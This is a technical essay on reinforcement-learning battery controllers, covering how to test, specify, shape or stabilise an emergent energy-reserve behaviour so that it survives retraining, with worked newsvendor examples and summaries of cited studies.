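### Comparing the actions of two policies

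Several other tools can compare or test policies, and some can find changes the operator didn't think to look for, but each can miss a lost reserve.

The most direct way to compare the old and new policies is to run both on the same states and measure how much their action probabilities differ. One such measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is zero if the policies are identical and one if they never choose the same action. Some methods for making training runs more consistent penalise this kind of divergence.

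The average distance between policies can give too much weight to unimportant differences. Suppose a new controller charges from three to four in the morning instead of from two to three, at the same price. Its actions differ completely in eight of the day's 96 decisions, so its average distance from the old policy is 0.083. Another controller sells with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1 for two hours on uncertain evenings, which are one evening in 20. Its average distance is only 0.003, although it has lost the reserve.

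Measuring the distance only on uncertain evenings would correct this imbalance. But the distance gives only the size of the change, not its direction, so it still wouldn't show whether the new policy holds more charge or less.

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) developed a way to show people where two policies disagree. Their algorithm runs one policy in a simulation and checks which action the other would choose in each state. When the actions differ, it runs the second policy from that state for a few steps, then returns to the point of disagreement. It ranks the disagreements by the difference between the two policies' value estimates for the states they reach, and shows the highest-ranked ones. In user studies with a simple computer game and a driving simulator, this helped people identify the better of two agents.

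For the battery, the ranking could place the most important disagreement, the loss of a reserve, too low. It relies on the agents' own value estimates, so that loss will rank low if neither agent has learned what stored energy is worth. Amitai and Amir also followed each disagreement for only five or ten steps. For a battery controlled in 15-minute steps, that is at most two and a half hours, so a shortage five hours later would be missed. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses a similar method but records the final state that each policy reaches. For a battery, that state would include the charge, so the comparison could reveal a difference in reserve before a shortage occurred.

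### Testing known relationships

Probe scenarios are a form of *metamorphic testing*, a software engineering method used when nobody knows the exact correct output. The tester specifies how the output should change when the input changes. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft that should use more thrust to land when gravity is stronger. For the battery, the rule could be that the reserve must not fall when uncertainty rises.

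They point out that satisfying such a rule is necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. A controller that always keeps the battery full satisfies the battery rule, as does one whose reserve rises by a negligible amount. This is why the pass mark above specifies a range for $\beta$ rather than just its sign.

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract rules from a trained policy, extend them to related situations and force the policy to follow them. For example, if the policy has learned to go north towards food in a maze, it should probably also go south towards food in the mirror-image situation. If following the extended rule increases the reward, the policy has a weakness. They found weaknesses in all 11 environments they tested. But experts generally have to write the relationships between situations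 by hand, the method needs a limited set of separate actions, and it could easily miss a response that adds only 0.7% to the return.

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which trains a second agent on records of the first agent's behaviour and runs both from the same starting points. The method reports a fault whenever the second agent receives more reward. On five simulated control tasks, it found an average of 2,518 faults per task.

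This can reveal missed rewards that nobody had thought to test for. But it can't detect a difference in reserve that leaves the return unchanged, and it assumes an environment without randomness. It could even classify a reserve as a fault if applied to a battery with random forecast errors. In the earlier credit-assignment example, selling on an uncertain evening earned more than holding in 92 cases out of 100, although holding was better on average.

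A new failure on any test needs investigation. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests learned simulators of the world, treats such a failure as a signal to inspect rather than proof of a fault. It also shows how summaries can hide changes. Its summary groups tests by their results under several configurations, so a test that newly fails under one configuration and newly passes under another can stay in the same group. Similarly, a controller could lose its response on winter evenings, gain one on summer evenings and keep the same average $\beta$.

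### Explaining a single policy

Engineers sometimes approximate a neural policy with a simpler model that people can read. Montana and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate their reactor controller. The tree predicted the controller's actions with up to 97% accuracy and helped reveal the odd behaviour at impossible temperatures.

However, the tree used only two of the policy's seven inputs, the current temperature on each side of the loop. The researchers left out the other five, which are earlier temperatures and the tilt of the submarine, to keep the tree readable, so it can't show how the policy responds to them. Similarly, if uncertain evenings make up 5% of the data, a tree that ignores uncertainty could imitate a battery controller with 95% accuracy and still miss the reserve it keeps on those evenings.

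Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributes to a decision. In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control*, Nejati Amiri and Guéniat (2026) applied two such methods, SHAP and LIME, to a PPO controller for a village microgrid in India. SHAP divides the difference between a policy's output and its average output among the inputs, and LIME fits a simple model around a single decision. Using SHAP, they found that high demand from businesses made the controller less likely to discharge the battery, "possibly to reserve energy for higher-priority loads".

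That is a reasonable hypothesis, but an attribution describes how an input relates to an action and doesn't establish what the action achieves. The inputs also overlap, since one is renewable generation minus all demand, including business demand. The result therefore depends partly on how the method divides credit among the inputs. The policy receives no forecast, so the attributions can't show how it would respond to an uncertain one. An operator could test the hypothesis by changing only the business demand and checking whether more energy remains for essential loads later.

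Nejati Amiri and Guéniat also ran the trained policy through 4,000 simulated nine-day periods with different solar and wind output. Periods with a higher average charge had better resilience. More sun and wind could cause both, so this doesn't show that the policy raised its charge as a precaution. The simulations are strong evidence of how well this policy copes with varying generation, but they provide no evidence of how another training run would turn out, because all 4,000 used the same policy.

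### Proving a property

Formal verification can prove that a network satisfies a condition for every input in a specified range, including combinations that no test sampled. An operator could try to prove that the policy never sells when $\sigma$ is above 18 and the battery is less than half full. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) use verification in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* to measure how fully a policy follows a preferred behaviour, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

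However, someone has to think of the property first. In their work on power grids, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini note that writing properties by hand may be infeasible for complex tasks. They also note that verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every case, and they therefore think it takes too much computation to use during training. Checking one finished policy takes far less, but a large network could still be hard to check.

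A proof about individual decisions also doesn't cover their effects over time. The policy might never sell under the specified conditions but still enter the evening with too little charge, because it sold earlier when $\sigma$ was 17. To rule this out, the operator would have to verify the policy together with a model of the battery and its surroundings over many steps, or simulate full episodes.

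### Testing every new policy

Suppose a clinic relies on a battery for five hours of backup, and the operator's safety case depends on the controller holding extra charge when an outage is likely. Tests of the current controller support the claim that it does this, but only for that controller. If the behaviour is emergent, nothing outside the policy enforces it and a replacement might not have learned it, so the operator has to test the replacement before making the same claim.

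Previous successes reduce the expected risk but can't replace this test. After 59 successful runs, the failure rate could still be about 5%, which may be far too high for a clinic. Knowing that the reward implies keeping a reserve isn't enough either, since some of Vemula and Gajula's runs ended with nearly empty batteries despite a penalty for outages.

Further training of the same network also produces a new policy. Schaul and colleagues found that a single update could change the preferred action in 9% of states, so a test result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next. Even without retraining, the operator should repeat the test if the inputs change, for example when new forecasting software gives $\sigma$ on a different scale.

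The tests take little computing time compared with training. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat ran their 4,000 simulations in about 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop. They estimate that training the policy took about 300 times as much computation as all its decisions in those simulations. Designing good probe scenarios is harder, but the operator can reuse most of them for the next controller.

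## Should the behaviour be specified, stabilised or left to training?

Tests show whether a new controller holds more charge on uncertain days, but they don't make that behaviour more likely. An operator who depends on the reserve can add it to the reward or require it with a rule, change the objective so that caution scores higher, or train in ways that keep new policies close to the old one. Some of these measures keep the battery fuller but make the controller respond less to uncertainty.

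### Adding a charge term to the reward

Hu and colleagues penalised storage charge outside a band from 40% to 60%. Their tests of hand-written controllers suggest that keeping the storage near half full helps keep the grid running. One controller knew the exact load and matched generation to it, leaving the storage to absorb any difference. It kept the simulated grid running for an average of 2,106 out of 3,000 five-minute steps. A second version also steered the storage gently back towards half full, and it lasted all 3,000 steps in each of five scenarios. The trained policies, whose reward included this penalty, lasted 3,000 steps in all 75 tests under normal load variation.

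This grid needs a controller that manages the charge level, but the reward may not have needed the extra term for the charge band. It already deducted 50 points when an episode ended early, which happened whenever the storage reached a limit, so policies scored better if they stayed away from both limits. Hu and colleagues didn't train policies without that term, so we don't know whether it changed what the policies learned.

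A fixed band can also weaken the behaviour in the running example. In the newsvendor problem with $c=1$ and $p=20$, the best reserves are 16 units on calm evenings and 33 on uncertain ones. Adding a penalty equal to the square of the reserve's distance outside a band of 20 to 25 units changes the best reserves to about 20 and 25.5, so the change in reserve per unit of $\sigma$ falls from 1.6 to 0.6. On uncertain evenings, the battery runs short 10% of the time instead of 5%. Even a policy trained perfectly with this penalty would fail the probe test from the previous section.

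The designer could let the target move with the forecast, for example by penalising departures from $1.645\,\sigma$. This preserves the response, but the designer has to solve the problem by hand, and again whenever the costs change. If the shortage cost dropped from 20 to 5, the best reserve would fall to $0.84\,\sigma$, but the penalty would still favour $1.645\,\sigma$.

The weight of a reward term is also hard to choose. In *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage*, Tapia, Castellano and colleagues (2025) added a reward for a simulated battery to stop trading and save its energy for critical hours. The 10 MWh battery started each day half full and was meant to end it with between 5 and 7 MWh. The reward was larger the earlier the battery stopped, and a separate penalty applied if its final charge fell outside that range. They used price data from PJM and trained one of their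 controllers by deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network.

With a payment of $5 or $10 an hour, this controller traded until hour 23 on average. At $15, it stopped in the first hour and earned $360, all from the payment. An operator who raised the payment from $10 to $15 would have gone from barely reducing trading to stopping it completely.

The term also didn't reliably produce what the operator wanted. Tapia and colleagues report that their learned controllers tended to end the day with about 3 to 4 MWh, below the target band. The payment rewarded stopping even when the battery held too little charge. The penalty for missing the band was meant to prevent this, but raising it a hundredfold made the deep Q-learning controller stop in the first hour even at a payment of $5.

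The timing of a penalty matters too. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* that designers often can't anticipate when the crucial action leading to a failure will occur. If a reward penalises low charge only at the evening peak, the sale that caused the low charge may have happened at noon, and the algorithm again has to connect the penalty to the sale.

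### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers can also add rewards that make learning faster without changing which policy is best. The standard method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to each reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a sequence of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, as the critic's predictions did in GAE:

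$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential does not depend on what the controller does next, so if the final potential is zero, or so far in the future that discounting removes it, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

In the credit-assignment example, selling a kilowatt-hour earned 10 cents and led to a discounted expected penalty of 30 cents. If the potential is set to 30 cents for each kilowatt-hour in the battery, selling one earns 10 cents and loses 30 cents of potential in the same step. The controller then receives a loss of 20 cents immediately instead of waiting five hours for a rare penalty. A well-trained critic would give the same signal.

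By the next morning the household has used the energy, and holding has lost the 30 cents of potential as well. Selling totals −50 cents and holding −30 cents, a difference of 20 cents, as before. Without the shortage penalty in the original reward, selling totals −20 cents and holding still totals −30 cents, so selling is better by 10 cents and the best policy sells. The shaping term favoured holding at first but had no lasting effect on which choice was better.

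Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based reward shaping preserves the best policy. They also proved that any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original, can change the best policy in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the result also covers potentials that change during training, as long as the shaping reward for each step uses the old state's potential at the time the controller leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the controller arrives.

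The final potential is easy to get wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it has to be zero even when an episode ends only because a time limit has passed. If the battery's episode stops at midnight and the program doesn't set the potential to zero, a full battery keeps its potential of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The shaping term then rewards ending the day full, and the new policy may hold charge that the original reward didn't justify holding.

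Other bonuses have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of generated reward functions, warns that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour is best, and that bonuses at every step can favour longer episodes. A battery controller that received a bonus for every kilowatt-hour charged, with no matching deduction for discharging, could collect more reward by repeatedly charging and discharging. With a potential-based bonus, cycling back to the starting charge would give a policy no added advantage over others.

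Shaping doesn't always speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25-by-25 grid using the best possible potential, the true value of each state. Q-learning converged quickly when its initial value estimates were zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. The initial estimates matter because shaping acts much like a change to them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that has the potential added to its initial estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks.

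Shaping is useful in retraining when the reward favours keeping a reserve but some runs don't learn to keep one, as seems to have happened in Vemula and Gajula's runs with nearly empty batteries. When two policies earn the same return, shaping may influence which one a run learns, but it can't require either.

### Rules that override the policy

A hard floor on the charge works for every seed because the software enforces it after the policy has chosen an action. The guarantee depends only on whether the rule's own conditions hold, not on the reward, the critic or the training data.

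The level of the floor matters. In the newsvendor example, a policy that holds no reserve costs 119.7 per evening, and one that follows $\sigma$ costs 30.9. A floor of 16 units, the best reserve for calm evenings, limits the cost to 41.6 even if the policy has learned nothing, which recovers 88% of the difference. If the policy has learned the correct response, this floor adds almost nothing to the cost, because the policy never goes lower anyway. A floor of 26 units would limit the cost of a bad policy to 35.3, but it would make a good policy hold too much on calm evenings and raise its cost from 30.9 to 33.8.

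A low floor with a learned response above it is therefore a good compromise. If training fails, the operator loses the response to uncertainty but keeps most of the protection.

The rule also has to state when the battery may use the reserve. If the floor still applies during a blackout, the household loses power while the battery still holds energy. If the battery is below the floor, the rule also needs enough time to recharge it, as the storm alert rule does.

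Tapia and colleagues report that California's grid operator also proposed a floor, a minimum state of charge to keep batteries that can run for several hours available in the evening. They object that such rules can be inefficient and complicated to implement, and present their payment as an alternative. But their own comparison shows the advantage of a constraint. A conventional optimiser that had to end the day inside the target band in a required share of scenarios left the battery with 5 MWh, whereas the learned controllers, which were only penalised for missing the band, tended to miss it.

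A floor can also hide a policy that has learned nothing, because operating records show a reasonable reserve either way. The operator can test for this by running the policy in a simulator without the floor. If the floor was also active during training, shortages were rarer, so the policy had less chance to learn when to hold more than the minimum.

### Changing the objective

Specific rules require someone to know in advance what caution looks like. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues aimed to avoid this in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025; first preprint 2021) by training policies to perform well under unfavourable assumptions.

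Their first task used images of handwritten digits. The agent earned a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for asking for help. They then showed it pictures of clothing or letters, for which it had never received a reward. A cautious agent should ask for help, but the researchers didn't tell it that asking was safe.

The experiment used 2,000 neural networks trained to predict the reward of each action, each with different initial weights and a different order of examples. On an unfamiliar picture, the networks predict different rewards for the digit actions, but they all predict 0.25 for asking for help. The algorithm draws $N$ networks at random, finds the $k$ that give the current policy the lowest value, improves the policy for those, and repeats. With $k=1$ and $N=20$, it optimises the policy for nearly the worst prediction, while with $k=N$ it optimises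 for the ordinary average.

In their preprint, Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that the policy with the most cautious setting asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters when the algorithm considered each picture separately. That was 46 and 69 times as often, respectively, as a policy that relied on a single network. On ordinary digits, the cautious policy almost never asked for help and answered at least 96% correctly. When one calculation covered all the pictures at once, the cautious policy asked for help on only 29% of clothing pictures and 6% of letters.

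Another experiment used a simple driving task in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road during testing. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, although nobody had labelled slow driving as safe. Ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed.

The method depended on having enough data. When the networks learned from only 1% of the digits, a more cautious setting did not make the policy ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking always gave the same reward. An operator who retrains on a short record could have this problem when caution matters most.

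The results don't transfer directly to the battery. The method handles uncertainty about rewards but assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state, and the implementation works only when it can list every state. A battery's main uncertainty is about future demand and outages. The driving task does resemble controlling the battery during a storm unlike any in the training data, when several models could predict different outcomes.

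For ordinary forecast errors, a simpler change has a similar purpose. Instead of the average cost, training can minimise the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of evenings, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. In the newsvendor problem, the best reserve then satisfies

$$P(e>r^*) = \frac{\alpha c}{p},$$

provided that shortages are rarer than $\alpha$. Looking only at the worst fifth of evenings therefore has the same effect as making shortages five times as expensive. With $p=20$, the best reserves rise from 16 and 33 units to 23 and 47.

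The change matters more when the penalty for shortages is low. At $p=2$, the ordinary objective gives a reserve of zero however uncertain the forecast is. With $\alpha=0.2$, the best reserves are 13 and 26 units, so the changed objective implies a response that the ordinary one did not.

At $p=20$, the larger reserves raise the average cost by about 16%, and training becomes noisier because only a fifth of the simulated evenings count towards the objective. A risk-averse objective rewards holding a reserve more strongly, but training can still fail to produce this behaviour.

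### Staying close to the old policy

If the current controller already has the behaviour, the operator can penalise its replacement for acting differently. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities for each action. It is zero if the policies are identical. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard result for a penalty of strength $\alpha$ (here a weight, not the fraction of evenings above). The best new policy multiplies the old probabilities by a factor that grows with the value of each action:

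$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Suppose an old policy sells on only 10% of uncertain evenings, and after a calm training period the new value estimates wrongly make selling look 10 cents better than holding. With $\alpha$ at 2 cents, the new policy sells on 94% of those evenings, so the old behaviour is lost. It sells on 23% with $\alpha$ at 10 cents and on 12% with $\alpha$ at 50 cents.

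However, the penalty has the same effect if selling really has become better, for example because a new power line has made shortages nearly impossible. It also preserves the old policy's mistakes and incidental habits. The operator has to decide whether to trust the old behaviour more than the new data.

The penalty preserves behaviour only in the situations where the algorithm applies it. If the new data contain no uncertain evenings, the operator has to add stored ones, as Wołczyk and colleagues did with stored data to stop their robot arm from forgetting. If the operator includes the probe scenarios in this set, the final test will need different ones.

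Imitation is a more direct version of the same idea. The new network first learns to copy the old policy's actions in recorded situations, then continues with ordinary training. This is useful when the old weights no longer fit, for example because the number of inputs has changed. But the copy may differ from the original in situations the recordings didn't cover, as Gross and colleagues' taxi networks did when they had more jobs to complete.

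### Sampling rare events more often

If shortages are too rare in the data for a controller to learn from them, the operator can sample rare conditions, such as storms or large forecast errors, more often than they happen. Tapia and colleagues describe the standard correction, *importance sampling*. If a condition has probability $P$ in reality and $P'$ in training, each sample of it receives the weight $P/P'$.

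In the earlier example, one day in 200 had conditions that caused a shortage if the reserve was low, so a 60-day sample had a 74% chance of containing none. If training samples such days one time in ten, that chance falls to 0.2%. To keep the average correct, each of these days then has a weight of 0.05 and each ordinary day a weight of about 1.1. This replaces a rare $4 penalty with a frequent one of 20 cents, which gives the algorithm many more opportunities to learn from it.

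Without the weights, the controller would learn as if dangerous days were 20 times as common and hold too much. The operator may accept that as a deliberate safety margin, but it changes the objective rather than just helping the controller learn. The method also requires a list of rare conditions and a reasonable estimate of how common they are. Weighting can't add an event like Winter Storm Uri to a record that doesn't include it, so the operator would have to simulate it.

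### Making independent runs agree

A penalty for departing from the old policy needs an old policy. Hussing and colleagues aimed to make separate training runs agree without any of them having access to the others. They measure disagreement by taking two independent runs, comparing their action probabilities in each state, and averaging over the states that policies from this algorithm visit:

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

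In the experiments, $D$ is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. A policy that ignored the state and always acted the same way would get a perfect score, so the measure is meaningful only together with the return.

The method uses policies that choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a *temperature*. At a low temperature, the policy nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and at a high one it acts almost randomly. Two runs with slightly different estimates can therefore act in opposite ways at a low temperature but similarly at a high one.

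For example, one run estimates that selling is 5 cents better than holding, and another estimates that it is 5 cents worse. At a temperature of 1 cent, the first sells 99.3% of the time and the second 0.7%. At a temperature of 20 cents, the first sells 56% of the time and the second 44%.

Hussing and colleagues prove that the temperature $\alpha$ is high enough if it is at least $\Delta/\kappa$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two runs' estimates in a state. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities has two parts. One is the difference in estimated value divided by $\alpha$, which is at most $\kappa$. The other comes from the sums that normalise each policy's probabilities. Every term in one sum is within a factor of $e^\kappa$ of the matching term in the other, so the logarithms of the sums also differ by at most $\kappa$. The KL divergence therefore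 can't exceed $2\kappa$.

In the example, $\Delta$ is 10 cents, so a temperature of 20 cents corresponds to $\kappa=0.5$. The two policies agree there mainly because neither strongly favours selling or holding. They can come to favour one strongly only when their value estimates converge and the temperature falls. The researchers prove that this happens in a simplified setting where both runs share the temperature, and that both runs end close to the best return.

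In practice, one run has no access to another's estimates. The QED algorithm instead trains two critics within each run and uses the disagreement between them as a substitute. It samples actions from the current policy, averages the critics' disagreement, giving more weight to larger differences, and scales the temperature accordingly. The temperature is usually high early in training and falls as the critics come to agree.

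A high temperature also causes a problem, because the policy tries actions for which the critics have little data. In a small test with two equally good actions, the researchers gave the algorithm data about only one. The policy found that action at a temperature of 0.1, but at 0.15 it followed the critic's mistaken estimates for untested actions and missed both good ones. They therefore applied QED to two algorithms that limit such errors, one of which also trains its critics on data from a learned model of the task.

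They tested both algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, such as running and hopping, with ten seeds for each. Disagreement between runs fell about a hundredfold, and a well-chosen setting caused no loss of return. The strictest setting reduced the return by about 5% for the algorithm with the learned model and by more than 10% for the other. The variation in return between seeds also fell by up to half for the algorithm with the learned model. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, the policies from three ordinary training runs began with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while those from three QED runs all began with the same wide jump.

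The main drawback is slower learning, since the policy has to explore until its critics agree. Fixing a high temperature instead gave a mean return about 7% lower than QED's at the lowest level of disagreement. On more complex tasks, increasing agreement reduced return more, and the runs often still differed noticeably.

This is the most direct evidence that a training method can make runs behave alike, but the experiments changed only the seed, so they don't show whether a controller retrained on a new year's data would behave like the previous one. Adding QED to a PPO battery controller would also take extra work, because standard PPO has one critic and doesn't choose actions from its value estimates.

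The average can also hide a difference in reserves, as it can between an old policy and a new one, so the operator should measure agreement on uncertain evenings separately.

Consistent runs can also share the same defect, as Detering and colleagues' ten bank regulators did. If a clipped penalty makes selling the best action, an algorithm that learns the same policy every time will learn one that keeps no reserve. Consistency makes such a defect easier to find, because testing one policy gives more evidence about the others.

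### Leaving the behaviour to training

If the behaviour is left to training, the controller can find responses that the designer did not anticipate. In the grid model of Keske and colleagues, the best amount of stored energy depended on so many conditions that a fixed band would often be wrong, and de Mars's combination of a learned policy with search did better than an explicit reserve rule. Retraining also adjusts an emergent reserve when forecasts improve or shortages become cheaper, without anyone revising a formula.

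In exchange, the operator has to test every new policy and keep a record of what to test for. The reward doesn't include the reserve, so an engineer who reads only the code wouldn't know that a clinic relies on it. Lambert and colleagues describe the general problem that, when many behaviours are possible, the specification leaves out much of what shapes them.

A *Reward Report* is a proposed document that describes a system, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions the system affects, its technical implementation, its evaluation and the plans for maintaining it. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), the section on purpose also covers performance measures and ways the system could fail. The report ends with a changelog that records when designers updated the system, why, and what they learned from observing it. Gilbert (2022), in *Reward Reports for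 Reinforcement Learning*, calls the changelog the central difference between Reward Reports and other machine-learning documentation.

For the battery, the report could state that the safety case depends on an extra 1.2 to 2.0 units of reserve per unit of $\sigma$, and that no term in the reward requires this. If a new version shortened the time step from 15 minutes to five, the changelog could record that change and the probe results before and after it. The next engineer would know which behaviour to check and which change to suspect if that behaviour disappeared.

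Lambert and colleagues offer example reports for a film recommender, a game-playing system and a hypothetical self-driving car. The examples show the format but don't test whether using it prevents the loss of a useful behaviour. A report can't make a policy keep a reserve, and it is useful only if someone updates it and runs the tests.

### Choosing between them

The choice depends on how much harm would follow if the behaviour disappeared, how precisely someone can state it, and whether the reward implies it. The greater the harm, the stronger the guarantee has to be. A behaviour that nobody can state precisely can't become a good rule, although part of it often can. If the reward doesn't imply the behaviour, better training won't produce it reliably.

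The operator can check whether the reward implies the behaviour by solving a simplified version of the problem exactly, as Keske and colleagues did, and calculating how much return a policy loses without the behaviour. The operator then needs to compare that loss with the spread between training runs. In Vemula and Gajula's study, this spread was much larger than the value of responding to outage risk at the lower penalty.

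| Harm if lost | How well can someone state it? | Does the reward imply it? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Precisely | Yes or no | Enforce it with a constraint, and test the conditions the constraint depends on |
| Severe | Only in part | Yes | Enforce the part that is clear, sample rare events more often, and test every new policy |
| Severe | Only in part | No | Correct the costs or use a risk-averse objective first, then proceed as in the row above |
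| Moderate | Precisely | No | Add a reward term whose target changes with conditions |
| Moderate | Poorly | Yes | Leave it to training, with shaping or rare-event sampling if runs miss it, and test it |
| Moderate | Poorly, but the old policy shows it | No | Stay close to the old policy, and review whether its behaviour is still right |
| Slight | Either | No | Let it vary, unless users need the controller to act predictably |

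For the clinic that needs five hours of backup, the operator can calculate the energy required and enforce it as a minimum charge, lifted only during an outage. The operator can then let training set any extra reserve for uncertain forecasts, because a failure there would no longer leave the clinic without its basic supply. A company that uses the same battery only for trading might need no minimum. If a shortage only means a missed sale, a new controller that holds less on uncertain days may simply be earning more.
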